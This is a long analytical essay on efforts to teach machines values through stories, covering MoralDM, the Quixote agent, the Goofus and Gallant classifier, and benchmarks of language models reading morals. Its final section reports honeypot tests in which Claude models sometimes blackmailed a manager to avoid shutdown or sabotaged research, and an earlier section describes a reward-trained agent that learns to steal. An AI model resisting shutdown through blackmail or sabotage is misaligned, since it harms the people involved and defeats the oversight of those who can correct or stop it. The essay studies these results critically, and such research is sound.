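Searching only generalisations was as accurate as the exhaustive method at every library size tested, and it needed the fewest attempts. Adding stories to a small library can, however, make a program's judgement worse. When the program searched single cases, its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent with four stored cases but fell to 75 per cent with seven. In the supplementary materials, Blass and Forbus explain that the program could search only twice and looked at no more than three cases each time, so in a larger library misleading cases could use up both searches before a good one appeared. They expected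 accuracy to recover with much larger libraries but did not test this.

The perfect scores depend partly on how the program rejects matches. Blass and Forbus replaced Dehghani's checks on outcomes and intention with a general one, which rejects a match if it implies something already known to be false about the new dilemma. They point out that, in this test, the program could therefore give only the right answer or no answer. The experiment measures how reliably each method reaches a suitable precedent, and is much weaker evidence of whether the program can tell right from wrong.

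People also did much of the moral analysis beforehand. Rules determined whether each option violated a protected value and whether it used harm as a means. The researchers added the right choice to each stored case, along with a reason, because parents usually tell children why something is right. They also edited some cases by hand, for instance to say that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. Blass and Forbus correctly write that the program followed the principle of double effect without receiving it explicitly, but the program did receive the one fact that separates the two cases in each pair, which is whether harm was used as a means.

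They also report that their exhaustive search was more accurate than the 2008 program on the same eight cases. The comparison may not be exact, because they took all their dilemmas from a study by Waldmann and Dieterich, while Dehghani says four of his came from Ritov and Baron.

None of the eight was a cultural story. Blass and Forbus hoped to move on to Aesop's fables, which would have been a much harder test. The trolley dilemmas specify who will die under each option, but readers have to work out for themselves how a fable about a lion and a mouse applies to people.

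### One culture, several answers

Both programs treat the majority's choice as correct, which is a problem when a culture is divided. Iranians split evenly over whether the boy in the surface version of the war story should die, so any single answer would misrepresent half of them. Blass and Forbus recognise this problem in an imagined case where a self-driving car must either hit a child or go over a cliff with its passenger. They argue that the choice should rest with the passenger, not the engineers, because two decent people might want different things. A personal library of stories and judgements could in principle represent such differences, but it would give the child no say in the decision.

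### Giving a language model a library

A developer who wanted to give a current language model a library of stories would probably use retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It does the same with a new question, finds the stories with the closest embeddings, and adds those stories to the model's input. Nobody has to translate the stories into logic, and the search stays fast with millions of texts.

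Retrieval by embedding is a better version of MAC/FAC's first stage, without a separate second one. An embedding can capture more than a list of concepts, including, in part, who did what to whom, but texts on the same subject still tend to have similar embeddings. A question about a colleague whom everyone is ignoring might retrieve advice on office life well before the Good Samaritan. The language model then has to do the mapping and evaluation itself as it reads. It can handle far more varied language than MoralDM could, but it produces no similarity score or intention check for anyone to inspect, and the explanation it writes may not describe how it reached its answer.

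Dehghani's altered stories would be a useful test of such a system. Researchers could record which story the search returned for each version, then see whether the model's advice changed with the story's surface details or its structure. They would also need to ask the same questions with the library switched off, because the language model's training data may have included the stories. In MoralDM, deleting three stories from the library was enough to remove their influence.

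## Quixote: rewarding a program for acting like a story's protagonist

MoralDM could use Pourya Vali's story only after people had translated it into logic and recorded that his intention was good. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, hoped a program could get such knowledge from the stories themselves. *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016) proposes that an artificial intelligence able to read and understand stories could learn the values a culture holds but seldom states. They called their system Quixote. *Robots could learn human values by reading stories, research suggests* (Flood, 2016) reports that Riedl chose the name because Cervantes's hero reads about chivalrous knights and decides to behave like them.

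The program Riedl and Harrison built learned from short accounts of an errand and a bank robbery, although the proposal was about a culture's whole literature.

### Why stories, and why dull ones

Nobody can write down every value a machine would need to behave well among people. Riedl told Vice that no large collection of moral and immoral behaviour exists to train a machine on, but that stories contain many examples of both. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls the aim *machine enculturation*, which means giving computers a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette. One of his examples is the tale of George Washington and the cherry tree. He also points out that stories often report characters' thoughts, which someone watching real behaviour cannot see.

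The same paper explains why such stories are hard for a machine to learn from. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already. A news report about a bank robbery describes what made it unusual, so a program that read only news reports might never learn what most robberies have in common. Riedl suggests that any story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier. His solution was to pay people to write typical stories.

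This is nearly the opposite of Dehghani and colleagues' argument that stories are valuable because they cover situations people seldom meet. Human listeners already know how ordinary life goes and can learn from the exceptions, but Quixote had to learn about ordinary life from its stories.

### From sixty accounts to a reward

Quixote builds on Scheherazade, an earlier system from Riedl's group that merges many accounts of one activity. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used 60 accounts in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, described how they thought a bank robbery would go. The workers had to write simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns, and to call the robber John and the bank teller Sally.

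The method then works as follows:

1. Scheherazade groups sentences with similar meanings, such as "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pulled out a gun." Each group becomes one event. The program discards sentences that fit no group.
2. It compares the events in pairs to find out which must come before which, and which never occur in the same story. The result is a *plot graph*, a map of the events and the orders in which they can happen.
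3. Quixote arranges the sequences that the graph allows into a *trajectory tree*. Two sequences share a branch until the point where they differ.
4. It matches each event to actions that the agent, the program being trained, can take in its simulated world. It compares embeddings of the words, and accepts a match if they are similar enough.
5. It gives the agent points for any action that moves it to the next event on a branch, and takes away a point for any other action.
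6. The agent practises many thousands of times and gradually learns which actions earn the most points. This is *reinforcement learning*.

The tree records how far through the story the agent has got. Without it, an agent that earned points for entering the bank could keep earning them by walking in and out forever. The agent learns by practice how to get from one event to the next, since a worker may write that John went to the bank without explaining how to get there.

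### The errand to the pharmacy

The best-known example involves a much more innocent activity, fetching medicine. In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) built a simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine, preferably a strong drug, which requires money and a prescription. A quarter of the time, a medical examination doesn't result in a prescription, but the agent can always buy a weaker drug without one. It can also steal what it needs. An agent rewarded only for getting the strong drug home would tend to steal it, because that takes the fewest actions.

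Harrison and Riedl ran this experiment without crowd workers. They drew the plot graph themselves, which gave 213 possible stories, and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. Each new event earned 10 points, reduced according to the share of stories that included it.

After 200,000 practice rounds, the agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money from the bank, bought the strong drug and went home. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor after going to the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug. All three sequences were among the 213 stories. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to follow a story when each step earns points. It is much weaker evidence that a program can get good values from stories, because the researchers had written a story in which the customer pays.

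Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl report a study of 83 people in *Learning from Stories*, a separate paper with almost the same title. Participants watched pairs of replays and chose the more humanlike one in each, making 199 comparisons in total. Each pair showed the Quixote agent and either an agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home or one that copied what the majority of three human players had done.

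| Quixote compared with… | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equally humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded only for the medicine | 74 | 20 | 14 |
| Agent copied from human players | 14 | 42 | 35 |

Viewers found Quixote clearly more humanlike than the simpler agent but less humanlike than the copy of real players. When the first examination failed, people kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote went to the bank on the way because that was more efficient. The judgements were also noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote and the human copy behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 viewers called one of them more humanlike. Viewers were asked about seeming human, so we can't tell from their answers whether they thought the agent had behaved well.

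One test removed events from the tree one at a time, as might happen if the software failed to match an event to an action. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it went back to stealing when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drug or buying the weak drug.

Suppose that buying the drug earns 8 points (an invented figure) and every other action loses 1. The agent must ask for the drug before buying it, so the honest course earns 7 points, while stealing loses 1. Without the reward for buying, asking and buying lose 2 points and stealing still loses only 1, so the agent steals. When the software matched "Buy strong drugs" to both purchasing the drug and simply picking it up, the agent also stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

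Someone who understands that stealing is wrong would not start stealing just because a story about shopping was missing one sentence. In remarks quoted in a forum post, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories.

### What the robbery stories taught

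The robbery experiment did use stories by ordinary people, and it shows more clearly what the method rewards. Harrison and Riedl first trained the program without stories. When it earned points for reaching any ending, it had the police arrive and arrest John before he took the money. When it earned points for John leaving with the money, it had him open the cash register, take the money and walk out without dealing with anyone.

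Harrison and Riedl counted both results as failures because neither followed any story in the collection. When the program was given the stories, with events matched to actions by hand, it acted out a robbery much as the workers had imagined one. This was a success for the experiment's purpose, which was to make believable video game characters, but as moral instruction it was worse than having the robber arrested at the start.

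The automatic matching could make things worse. At the strictest setting, the program found no action to match the events involving the police, so those events dropped out of the story. At the loosest, John kept showing Sally his gun, because the program had matched that action to many events, including one in which John only sees Sally. This behaviour still passed the researchers' test because it corresponded to a path through the tree, though they acknowledged that most people would probably find it unnatural.

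Quixote rewards whatever moves the plot forward. Georgia Tech's press release, which has the same name as the 2016 proposal, says that Quixote learns to act like a story's protagonist and not like the antagonist, but the method does not distinguish between them. In the robbery, it rewarded the actions of John, Sally and the police alike. The pharmacy agent behaved well because its stories were about a well-behaved customer.

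### A script in place of an analogy

Quixote's stories are set in the same kind of place where the agent will act. The bank in the story corresponds to the bank in the simulation, and the software matches them by comparing words. In the terms of structure-mapping theory, this depends largely on surface similarity. Quixote uses the order of events but doesn't represent the reasons for them, such as why a customer should pay.

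A cultural narrative would therefore be almost useless to Quixote. If Riedl and Harrison had given the pharmacy agent the story of the farmer who stops a train, little or nothing of it would be left to reward. The pharmacy world has no landslide, lamp or railway line, and Quixote removes any event that it cannot match to an action. Even Kim's story about returning extra change, which takes place in a shop, would help only if the agent had an action for returning money. *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, from the Atlanta public radio station WABE, describes programming robots with material such as children's stories, but the pharmacy and robbery experiments used no such material.

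Learning a script still has some value. Much of good conduct is knowing that people queue, ask and pay, and a robot that collects prescriptions may seldom need more. Georgia Tech's press release says that the technique suits robots with a limited purpose, and quotes Riedl calling it a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning. But later steps would have to include a way to recognise that two different situations require the same conduct. Riedl had used research on analogy in writing programs that create stories, but Quixote did not include it.

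### Goofus and Gallant

A later project by the same group aimed to teach a program a lesson that would apply beyond one setting. It used *Goofus and Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights* about two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus does not. Gallant might wait his turn for a swing, while Goofus pushes in. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) describes how the researchers used the strip to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts descriptions of behaviour into normative (what society expects) and non-normative.

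Most stories don't make explicit which of their characters' actions are right, so someone would have to label them. In this comic strip, the boy's name serves as the label.

The researchers then tested the classifier on descriptions from other sources without further training, an approach called *zero-shot transfer*. They took its performance as evidence that it could serve as a *prior*, an initial preference for proper behaviour that a program could bring to a new task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used the classifier this way to steer agents that also had tasks to complete in text-based worlds. Developers could train it once and use it for many tasks, whereas Quixote needed a new set of stories for each activity.

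This comes closer to moral transfer, since the classifier can judge an act that appeared in none of its stories. But it need not use analogy. It applies a general pattern from many examples, rather than retrieving a particular strip and matching Goofus to someone in the new situation. The pattern may have more to do with wording than with morals. If the comic often describes Goofus as grabbing and shouting, a classifier could do well by treating such words as signs of bad behaviour.

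Researchers could check this with sentences whose tone and content conflict. "Kim thanked the cashier and kept the extra four dollars" sounds polite but describes something dishonest. "Kim interrupted the cashier to point out the mistake" sounds a little rude but describes the right thing to do. A classifier that had learned about honesty should rate the second sentence higher.

The comic also covers a narrow range of cases. One boy is right and the other wrong every time, so it gives little guidance when both options have something in their favour, as in the farmer's dilemma.

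### Villains, antiheroes and whose stories

One worry about teaching machines through fiction is that its characters lie, steal and kill, and some of them prosper. Riedl replied on Science Friday, an American radio programme, that antiheroes are a small minority in everything a society has produced, and that a program would pick up the most common values.

This reply assumes that authors approve of what their stories most often show. Crime novels are full of murders, but nearly all of these novels present murder as wrong. A program has to recognise that judgement, and it can't do so by counting events. In the pharmacy experiment, events that occurred in more stories earned more points. If Harrison and Riedl had used the same rule for the robbery, where every story was about the same crime, greater agreement among the workers would only have strengthened the wrong lesson. The comic avoids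 the difficulty because its creators had already decided which boy was good.

As a different remedy, one commenter on the forum post that quoted Riedl suggested that a machine could start with simple tales of good and evil and move on to morally complicated ones, as children do. This would make the choice of the first stories even more important.

That raises the question of who should choose the stories. Riedl and Harrison accept that stories reflect the culture that produced them, and Riedl says a machine has to adopt the values of a particular society. On *Science Friday*, he argued against picking suitable stories by hand, because the people choosing might unintentionally reinforce some behaviour. That danger is real, but a large collection can have the same fault. It gives most weight to people who wrote a lot and whose work survived, so a minority's stories may hardly affect the result.

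In practice, the researchers chose the source material. They told the crowd workers what to write about, wrote the pharmacy stories themselves and trained the classifier on a single comic. The 2021 paper on the normative prior describes Gallant as an exemplary child in Western society when the comic was created, and says that the labels hold for that society. A classifier trained on the strip could easily end up judging behavior by the manners of one place and period rather than by morality in general.

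### After large language models

Large language models made most of this process unnecessary. Their training texts include many descriptions of ordinary errands, so they can explain how to collect a prescription without anyone commissioning 60 accounts or building a plot graph. Some developers have also returned to teaching good conduct through stories, by training language models on them directly.

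Language models can also try to identify what a story teaches, which Quixote did not do. In *Story Morals*, Hobson, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed methods for extracting the lessons of stories automatically with models such as GPT-4. The Goofus & Gallant comic has also remained in use, and *Highlights* allowed its strips to be released as a dataset with *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025).

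## What language models take from the stories of different cultures

A current language model's training texts almost certainly included many versions of the fable of the lion and the mouse, along with lessons and jokes that refer to it. Researchers studying what models have learned from such stories have mostly asked the models to name a story's moral.

Naming a story's moral is different from using it. In a story by Narvaez and colleagues, Kim returns four dollars of extra change. A model names the moral if it says that people should be honest even with strangers. It uses the moral to judge a dilemma if it is asked about a man whose bank has credited him with someone else's money and says he should report the mistake. It acts on the moral if it is handling a company's purchases, receives too large a refund and reports it without being told to. A model could do any one of these and fail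 at the others, as people can.

### Choosing the moral of a fable

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 709 short stories in English, mostly Aesop's fables and others from the Western tradition. The model must pick each story's recorded moral from five options. In one fable, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to a crane, who puts her head in his mouth and pulls the bone out. When she asks for the reward, he tells her she should be content to have got her head back unharmed. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

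The four wrong answers are there to catch different shortcuts:

- the moral of another fable with similar characters
- the moral of another fable, with adjectives added that suit this fable's characters
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote from a list of the characters' traits
- a moral that GPT-4o wrote after seeing only the first tenth of the story

One wrong answer for the fable of the wolf and the crane, "Desperation can turn foes into allies", is probably of the last kind. It fits the wolf's plea for help when he is in pain, but not his later refusal to pay the crane.

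| Model | Right moral | Similar characters | Added adjectives | Traits only | Opening only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 74% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 34% | 13% | 13% | 18% | 22% |

Guessing would give the right moral 20 per cent of the time. The larger models rarely chose a moral because it came from a fable with similar characters, although shared characters are what most often remind people of a story. Their most common mistake was to choose the moral written from the fable's opening. Marcuzzo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied too much on early details and too little on the whole plot. They may be right, but this was also the only wrong answer based on the fable's own events, so it probably fitted at least part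 of the story.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But other versions of the test suggest that a high score can be misleading for any model. In one version, the researchers replaced the right moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o chose this answer for only 30 per cent of the fables and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 17 per cent. In another, the two models judged each moral separately as true or false. Both accepted about 92 per cent of the right morals, but the published figures imply that they also accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones.

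The models also gave contradictory answers. In about 21 per cent of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly chose a moral over "None of the other options", it had labelled that same moral false. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure was 38 per cent. So the models were better at finding the best of five morals than at telling whether a given moral was right. Some of this may have little to do with morals, because a model that tends to avoid answering "none" would make the same mistake in a geography quiz. Marcuzzo and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have caused this tendency.

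### Memorised fables and official morals

A model may recall the usual moral of the wolf and the crane without reasoning about the story. Marcuzzo and colleagues consider this the main weakness of their test, since most models were probably trained on both the fables and their morals. They tried to reduce the problem by swapping characters for similar ones, adding adjectives from other fables, and putting empty sentences such as "It is what it is" at the beginning or end of the stories. The answers then included a moral to match the empty sentence, such as "Accept things as they are."

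Swapping the characters lowered GPT-4o's score only from 84 to 82 per cent, so the model was not just linking a fox or a crow to a particular moral. However, it could still have recognised a famous fable with a jackal in it, because the rest of the text was almost unchanged. With all the alterations together, its score fell to 72 per cent. It chose the morals added as traps about 11 per cent of the time, which accounts for most of the drop.

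Marcuzzo and colleagues see the drop as evidence of shallow reading and possibly of memorisation. However, the empty sentences may be less neutral than the researchers intended. Many fables end with a stated moral, so a reader who knows fables has some reason to take the last sentence seriously, even when it adds very little.

Some morals are also easy to pick without the story. In a preliminary test, models chose between the original moral and its opposite, such as "Appearances are deceptive" and "Appearances are truthful". GPT-4o was right 98 per cent of the time with the fable and 90 per cent without it, so knowing which sayings are common or sensible was nearly enough to choose correctly. Marcuzzo and colleagues left opposite morals out of the main test, partly because models almost never chose them.

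Another problem is that the test counts only one moral per fable as correct, although a fable can support several. The official moral was sometimes added long after the story was first told. Aesop's fable of the wolf and the raven had no moral until Roger L'Estrange gave it one in his 1692 translation. To check the answers, Marcuzzo and colleagues had two people choose the moral of each fable, allowing more than one if several seemed equally good. The researchers then replaced at least one answer for 152 of the 709 fables. They also updated morals that reflected outdated values, which made the answers more acceptable to modern readers but less faithful to the people who first told the stories.

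The researchers also had three models write morals in their own words. People rated how well each moral fitted its fable, and the averages were between 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5. Similarity to the official moral predicted these ratings only weakly, with correlations of about 0.3, so a program that scored morals by that similarity would often have given good ones low marks. Human ratings avoid that problem but can't rule out memorisation. To address memorisation, Marcuzzo and colleagues recommend writing new stories, which they acknowledge would take much more work.

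### The same lesson in an unlike story

A model that can find the moral of a new story may still not recognise the same moral in a story about something else. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly, using short stories that each illustrate a proverb. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. The model reads one story and chooses which of two others is analogous to it. A *near* analogy also has similar characters, actions or settings, while a *far* analogy shares little except the lesson.

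Suppose the first story is about a runner who trains with her coach through a freezing winter and wins a medal, and the proverb is "no pain, no gain". A distant analogy might be about a clerk who gives up his evenings to study accountancy and gets a better job. The misleading alternative might be about another runner with a coach, who enters every race she can and is too tired to finish any of them. This story looks more like the first than the clerk's does, but it has a different lesson.

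| Analogous story | Other story | GPT-4 correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | Looks different | 94% | 99% |
| Looks similar | Looks similar | 93% | 97% |
| Looks different | Looks different | 57% | 97% |
| Looks different | Looks similar | 29% | 91% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the lower score in the last row means that GPT-4 usually chose the story that looked similar. Shared actions misled it more than any other kind of similarity, as they also misled the third graders in Narvaez's study.

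The contrast with adults is more informative, because Sourati and colleagues showed GPT-4 both candidate stories. It therefore failed at recognising an analogous story, not at remembering one, which adults also find hard. The human scores come from only two research assistants, who answered 120 questions, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to explain.

These results come from a 2023 model and are little evidence of what models can do in late 2026. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) still describes performance on distant analogies as low and often worse than chance, but it is summarising earlier studies. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) treats as an open question whether models learn the underlying patterns of stories or exploit surface regularities on a very large scale. A newer model's score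 on the 2023 stories would also be hard to interpret, because Sourati and colleagues published the stories and later models may have trained on them.

The March 2026 paper on structural mapping also tries to combine language models with the older approach of programs such as MoralDM. A language model describes each story in more abstract terms, and a separate procedure then compares the structures. This could automate some of the work people had to do for MoralDM, and let researchers see whether a mistake came from the description or the comparison.

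### Readers in fourteen languages

Both tests rely on each story having one lesson, but readers can disagree about what that lesson is. In "The Ant and the Grasshopper", a hard-working ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper that has saved none. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper (2026) use this example in *Lessons Without Borders* to explain why they compared models with readers from different countries instead of with an official answer.

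The study used Wikipedia summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, including Egypt, Japan, Brazil and Hungary. Translation software put every summary into all 14 countries' languages, making 196 texts. Three people wrote a moral for each text, 588 people in all, and each was fluent in the text's language and lived in a region associated with it. Seven language models then did the same task, instructed to answer as a native speaker who had grown up in the relevant country.

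Wu and Piper compared the morals by converting each one into an embedding and scoring how close the embeddings were. Higher scores mean more similar morals, and a score of 1 would mean the embeddings pointed in the same direction.

| Two morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
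| A person and Gemini 2.5 Flash, same language | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in two different languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two different languages | 0.68 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals that were closer to a typical person's than two people's morals were to each other. An answer near the middle of a range is, on average, closer to the others than they are to one another, so this doesn't mean that the models understood the stories better. The five smaller models wrote morals that were further from people's than people's were from each other's.

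GPT-4o's morals for a Dutch detective novel are an example of middling answers. The word "justice" appeared in 12 of the 14. Its English moral was that justice sometimes requires bending the rules to protect loved ones. Human readers gave more varied morals. A Czech reader wrote that "Even an old hand can make a mistake", an English-speaking reader advised trusting one's gut, and a Korean reader thought that not knowing is sometimes a remedy.

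In a survey covering five of the stories, readers nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, including people from their own country. They read a story in their own language and chose the better of two morals. They also strongly preferred morals written for that story over morals written for another, so they weren't simply choosing whatever sounded wise. When both morals came from people, they slightly favoured the one from their own country.

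Wu and Piper conclude that the models flatten cultural differences, since their morals varied much less between languages than people's did, but the results support a weaker conclusion. People who shared a language agreed only about 0.01 more than people who didn't. Even the statistical significance of this difference is unclear, because the paper's text gives a p-value of .054 and its results table gives .005. Most of the variety among the human morals therefore came from differences between individuals, whatever their language. Different people wrote the human morals, while a single model wrote all 14 of its own morals for each story, and one person answering in 14 languages might also give similar answers.

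A fairer test of cultural flattening would have a model write several morals in each language. If the model had learned the differences between cultures, its morals should be more similar within a language than across languages, by about as much as people's morals are.

The instructions may also have made the models' morals more conventional. They told each model that its moral should reflect values that are "important and widely accepted in your culture", while the human readers only had to write the story's central lesson. When Wu and Piper used two models to sort the morals by the values they expressed, the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than the readers' morals did, and rarer ones such as power and pleasure less often.

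The choice of stories also matters. Most readers had probably never encountered these novels, and a Wikipedia summary leaves out much of what readers might disagree about. A story that a culture has retold for generations could produce larger differences. Iranians and Americans disagreed sharply about whether Dehghani's champion should lose on purpose, and they might well draw different morals from that story. Researchers could use Wu and Piper's method to test whether a model's answers differed in the same way.

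### From a proverb back to a story

Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026), in *Same Lesson, Different Story*, reversed the task by giving models a proverb and having them write a story around its lesson. Different cultures often express a similar lesson through different images. An Arabic proverb says someone who does not know a falcon will roast it, while an English one says you never miss the water till the well runs dry. Both are about failing to value something, but the falcon is also associated with prestige in Arab cultures.

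Alshaalan and colleagues used 414 proverbs and 15 languages. Four small models wrote one set of stories from the original English or Arabic proverbs and another set from translations into other languages, producing nearly 13,000 stories. The researchers then compared each story from an original proverb with the matching story from its translation.

By their measures, the overall meaning changed only modestly, while the characters, settings and events often changed a great deal. For "More haste, less speed", a model wrote about Mia, who rushes to a job interview and forgets her résumé. From the Italian version, it wrote about Samantha, who succeeds in a busy café by working quickly but calmly. The lesson is the same, but Mia ignores it and Samantha follows it.

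The researchers also measured how closely the words for each character or thing in a story were associated with power, by comparing them with terms such as "leader" and "victim". Characters and things that acted scored about the same in both sets, but those that were acted upon scored lower when the proverb was a translation. If that pattern is real, translation could change who seems weak in a story even when its lesson stays the same.

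The evidence that the lesson survived is weaker. It rests on embeddings, and two stories may have similar embeddings only because they share a subject. For instance, one of the paper's examples is the Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on", which is usually taken to mean that one should carry on despite critics. In the story from the original Arabic, a traveller called Ahmed rescues a puppy, which later protects his caravan, and he learns that unexpected companions can help us. The story includes a dog and a caravan but not the proverb's lesson. The story from the German translation, about a romance writer who keeps writing despite his disappointments, is closer to that lesson.

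The model seems to have treated the proverb's images literally in the original language and more freely in translation. A single pair cannot establish a general pattern, but it shows why human readers need to check whether two stories have the same lesson. Alshaalan and colleagues did not have human readers judge the stories, and they recommend that future studies do.

The results also do not show that the models removed cultural details on their own, because the main instructions asked for a story that was "modern, and culturally neutral". When a second set of instructions allowed any cultural setting, the stories differed more between languages, though Llama's still changed least. The paper reports that 96 per cent of story pairs changed who had agency and 69 per cent changed who had power. These figures come from 500 pairs that the researchers had ranked partly by how much such things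 changed, so they are a poor guide to the stories as a whole.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from translation. A model might write a very different story if someone reworded the proverb in the same language. Comparing stories from reworded proverbs with stories from translated ones would show whether translation has an effect beyond that of rewording.

### Judging a dilemma and acting on a lesson

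A model that can find the moral of a fable may still judge a new case badly. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested judgement with 1,852 difficult situations in six languages. They translated the situations and adapted the details to each culture. For example, Amazon might become the Korean company Naver. The model also reads about a character's values and has to say whether that character would find an action acceptable, or answer "ambiguous".

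In one case, a fire chief and his firefighters have taken wood from trees that the firefighters cut down while off duty. The character believes in strict ethics for public servants but also in forgiving honest mistakes, so the right answer to "Is the chief's punishment acceptable?" is "ambiguous". A small model selected ten relevant moral considerations, but its reasoning explicitly used only two, both in favour of upholding the rules, and it answered yes. A model could make the same mistake with a cultural story by naming its lesson correctly and then ignoring everything else that matters in the new situation.

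The right answer on this kind of test depends on the character's values, so a high score shows that a model can reason from someone else's values but doesn't show that it has adopted any of its own. The situations also come with the relevant values spelled out, whereas a person reasoning from a story has to work out which of its values apply.

Developers train models on stories about good conduct hoping to change how the models act, but none of these tests measures whether a model acts on a lesson. To find out, researchers could test one lesson in three tasks. A model would first name the moral of a new story about returning money, then judge the case of the man and his bank, and finally handle a company's accounts in a simulation where a supplier has refunded too much. The last task would not mention honesty or the story, and keeping the money would help the model meet its target. If models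 that did well on the first two tasks kept the money, their skill at finding morals would be a poor guide to their conduct.

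## Training language models on stories about well-behaved AI

In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that training on stories had changed how its Claude models act, at least in simulated dilemmas. Unlike fables or national legends, the stories were written by language models for this training, and their heroes are AI systems that behave as Anthropic would like Claude to. The result is still relevant to moral transfer because the stories did not describe the dilemmas in which Anthropic tested the models.

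### The blackmail test

In the best-known dilemma, the model handles email for an organisation. It learns from the messages that a manager called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can let the shutdown go ahead, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair. Kutasov and colleagues used similar tests in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They call such tests *honeypots* because each offers a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

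Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in the email scenario. Anthropic had safety-trained them almost entirely on chat conversations in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a gap in this training, rather than some part of it that accidentally encouraged blackmail. In their account, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on expectations from its original training text. It treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI often go, with the machine turning on people.

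A test about sabotaging cancer research gave this account some support. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good conduct partly to the Claude character, but the test does not show where the other characters' bad conduct came from.

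### What the stories added

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on machine-written texts that resemble a model's original training texts. These can be blog posts, podcast transcripts or stories, rather than the questions and answers used in chat training.

For the first experiment, the researchers used a model trained only to continue text. They gave it Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, followed by a note saying that Claude had written stories about superintelligent AI that embodied these principles. The model then wrote each story by continuing from a title. The stories were plainly fictional, and the researchers did not target them at blackmail or the other honeypots. They totaled 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words.

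After training a model on these stories, the researchers gave it ordinary chat training so it could hold a conversation. A comparison model received only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved less in the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction significant and show it in a chart, but they do not give a number.

The comparison model had no extra training documents, so the result could reflect something other than the good AI characters. A third model trained on equally long stories about an unrelated subject, such as gardeners, could have served as a control, as "The Tortoise and the Hare" did in the experiments on children's honesty.

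A later set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) focused on the characters' inner lives. Their AI characters set healthy boundaries, keep self-criticism under control and stay calm in difficult conversations, while the narration describes their reasoning and feelings. Many of the stories are about ordinary exchanges with users. Kutasov and colleagues added the set to documents about the constitution and compared the result with training on the documents alone. Rates of blackmail and other honeypot misconduct were 1.3 to 3 times lower with the stories. This is the best evidence in the report that stories have an effect beyond that of the documents, although the models trained on the stories were also trained on more text. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would work as well.

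Their most striking result for document training, a fall in the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, comes from a large collection that combined documents about the constitution with stories, so it doesn't show how much the stories contributed. In the appendix, a mixture of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, brought the rate down from over 60 per cent to 25. The rate was still falling as the collections approached 350 million tokens, so more text might help further, but even 19 per cent is a high rate of blackmail.

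### Correct actions and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chat transcripts. They generated thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots and kept the transcripts in which the assistant refused to misbehave. For a different set of refusals, they gave the assistant extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training so that the model would have to learn the behavior from the responses alone.

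In one transcript without the instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, but mostly discusses vessel safety and downtime. In a transcript with the instructions, an AI refuses to alter performance data, explains that this would be falsification, and decides to object through proper channels. The actions are equally correct, but the responses with the instructions more often discuss ethical reasons.

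| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Average misconduct in three honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
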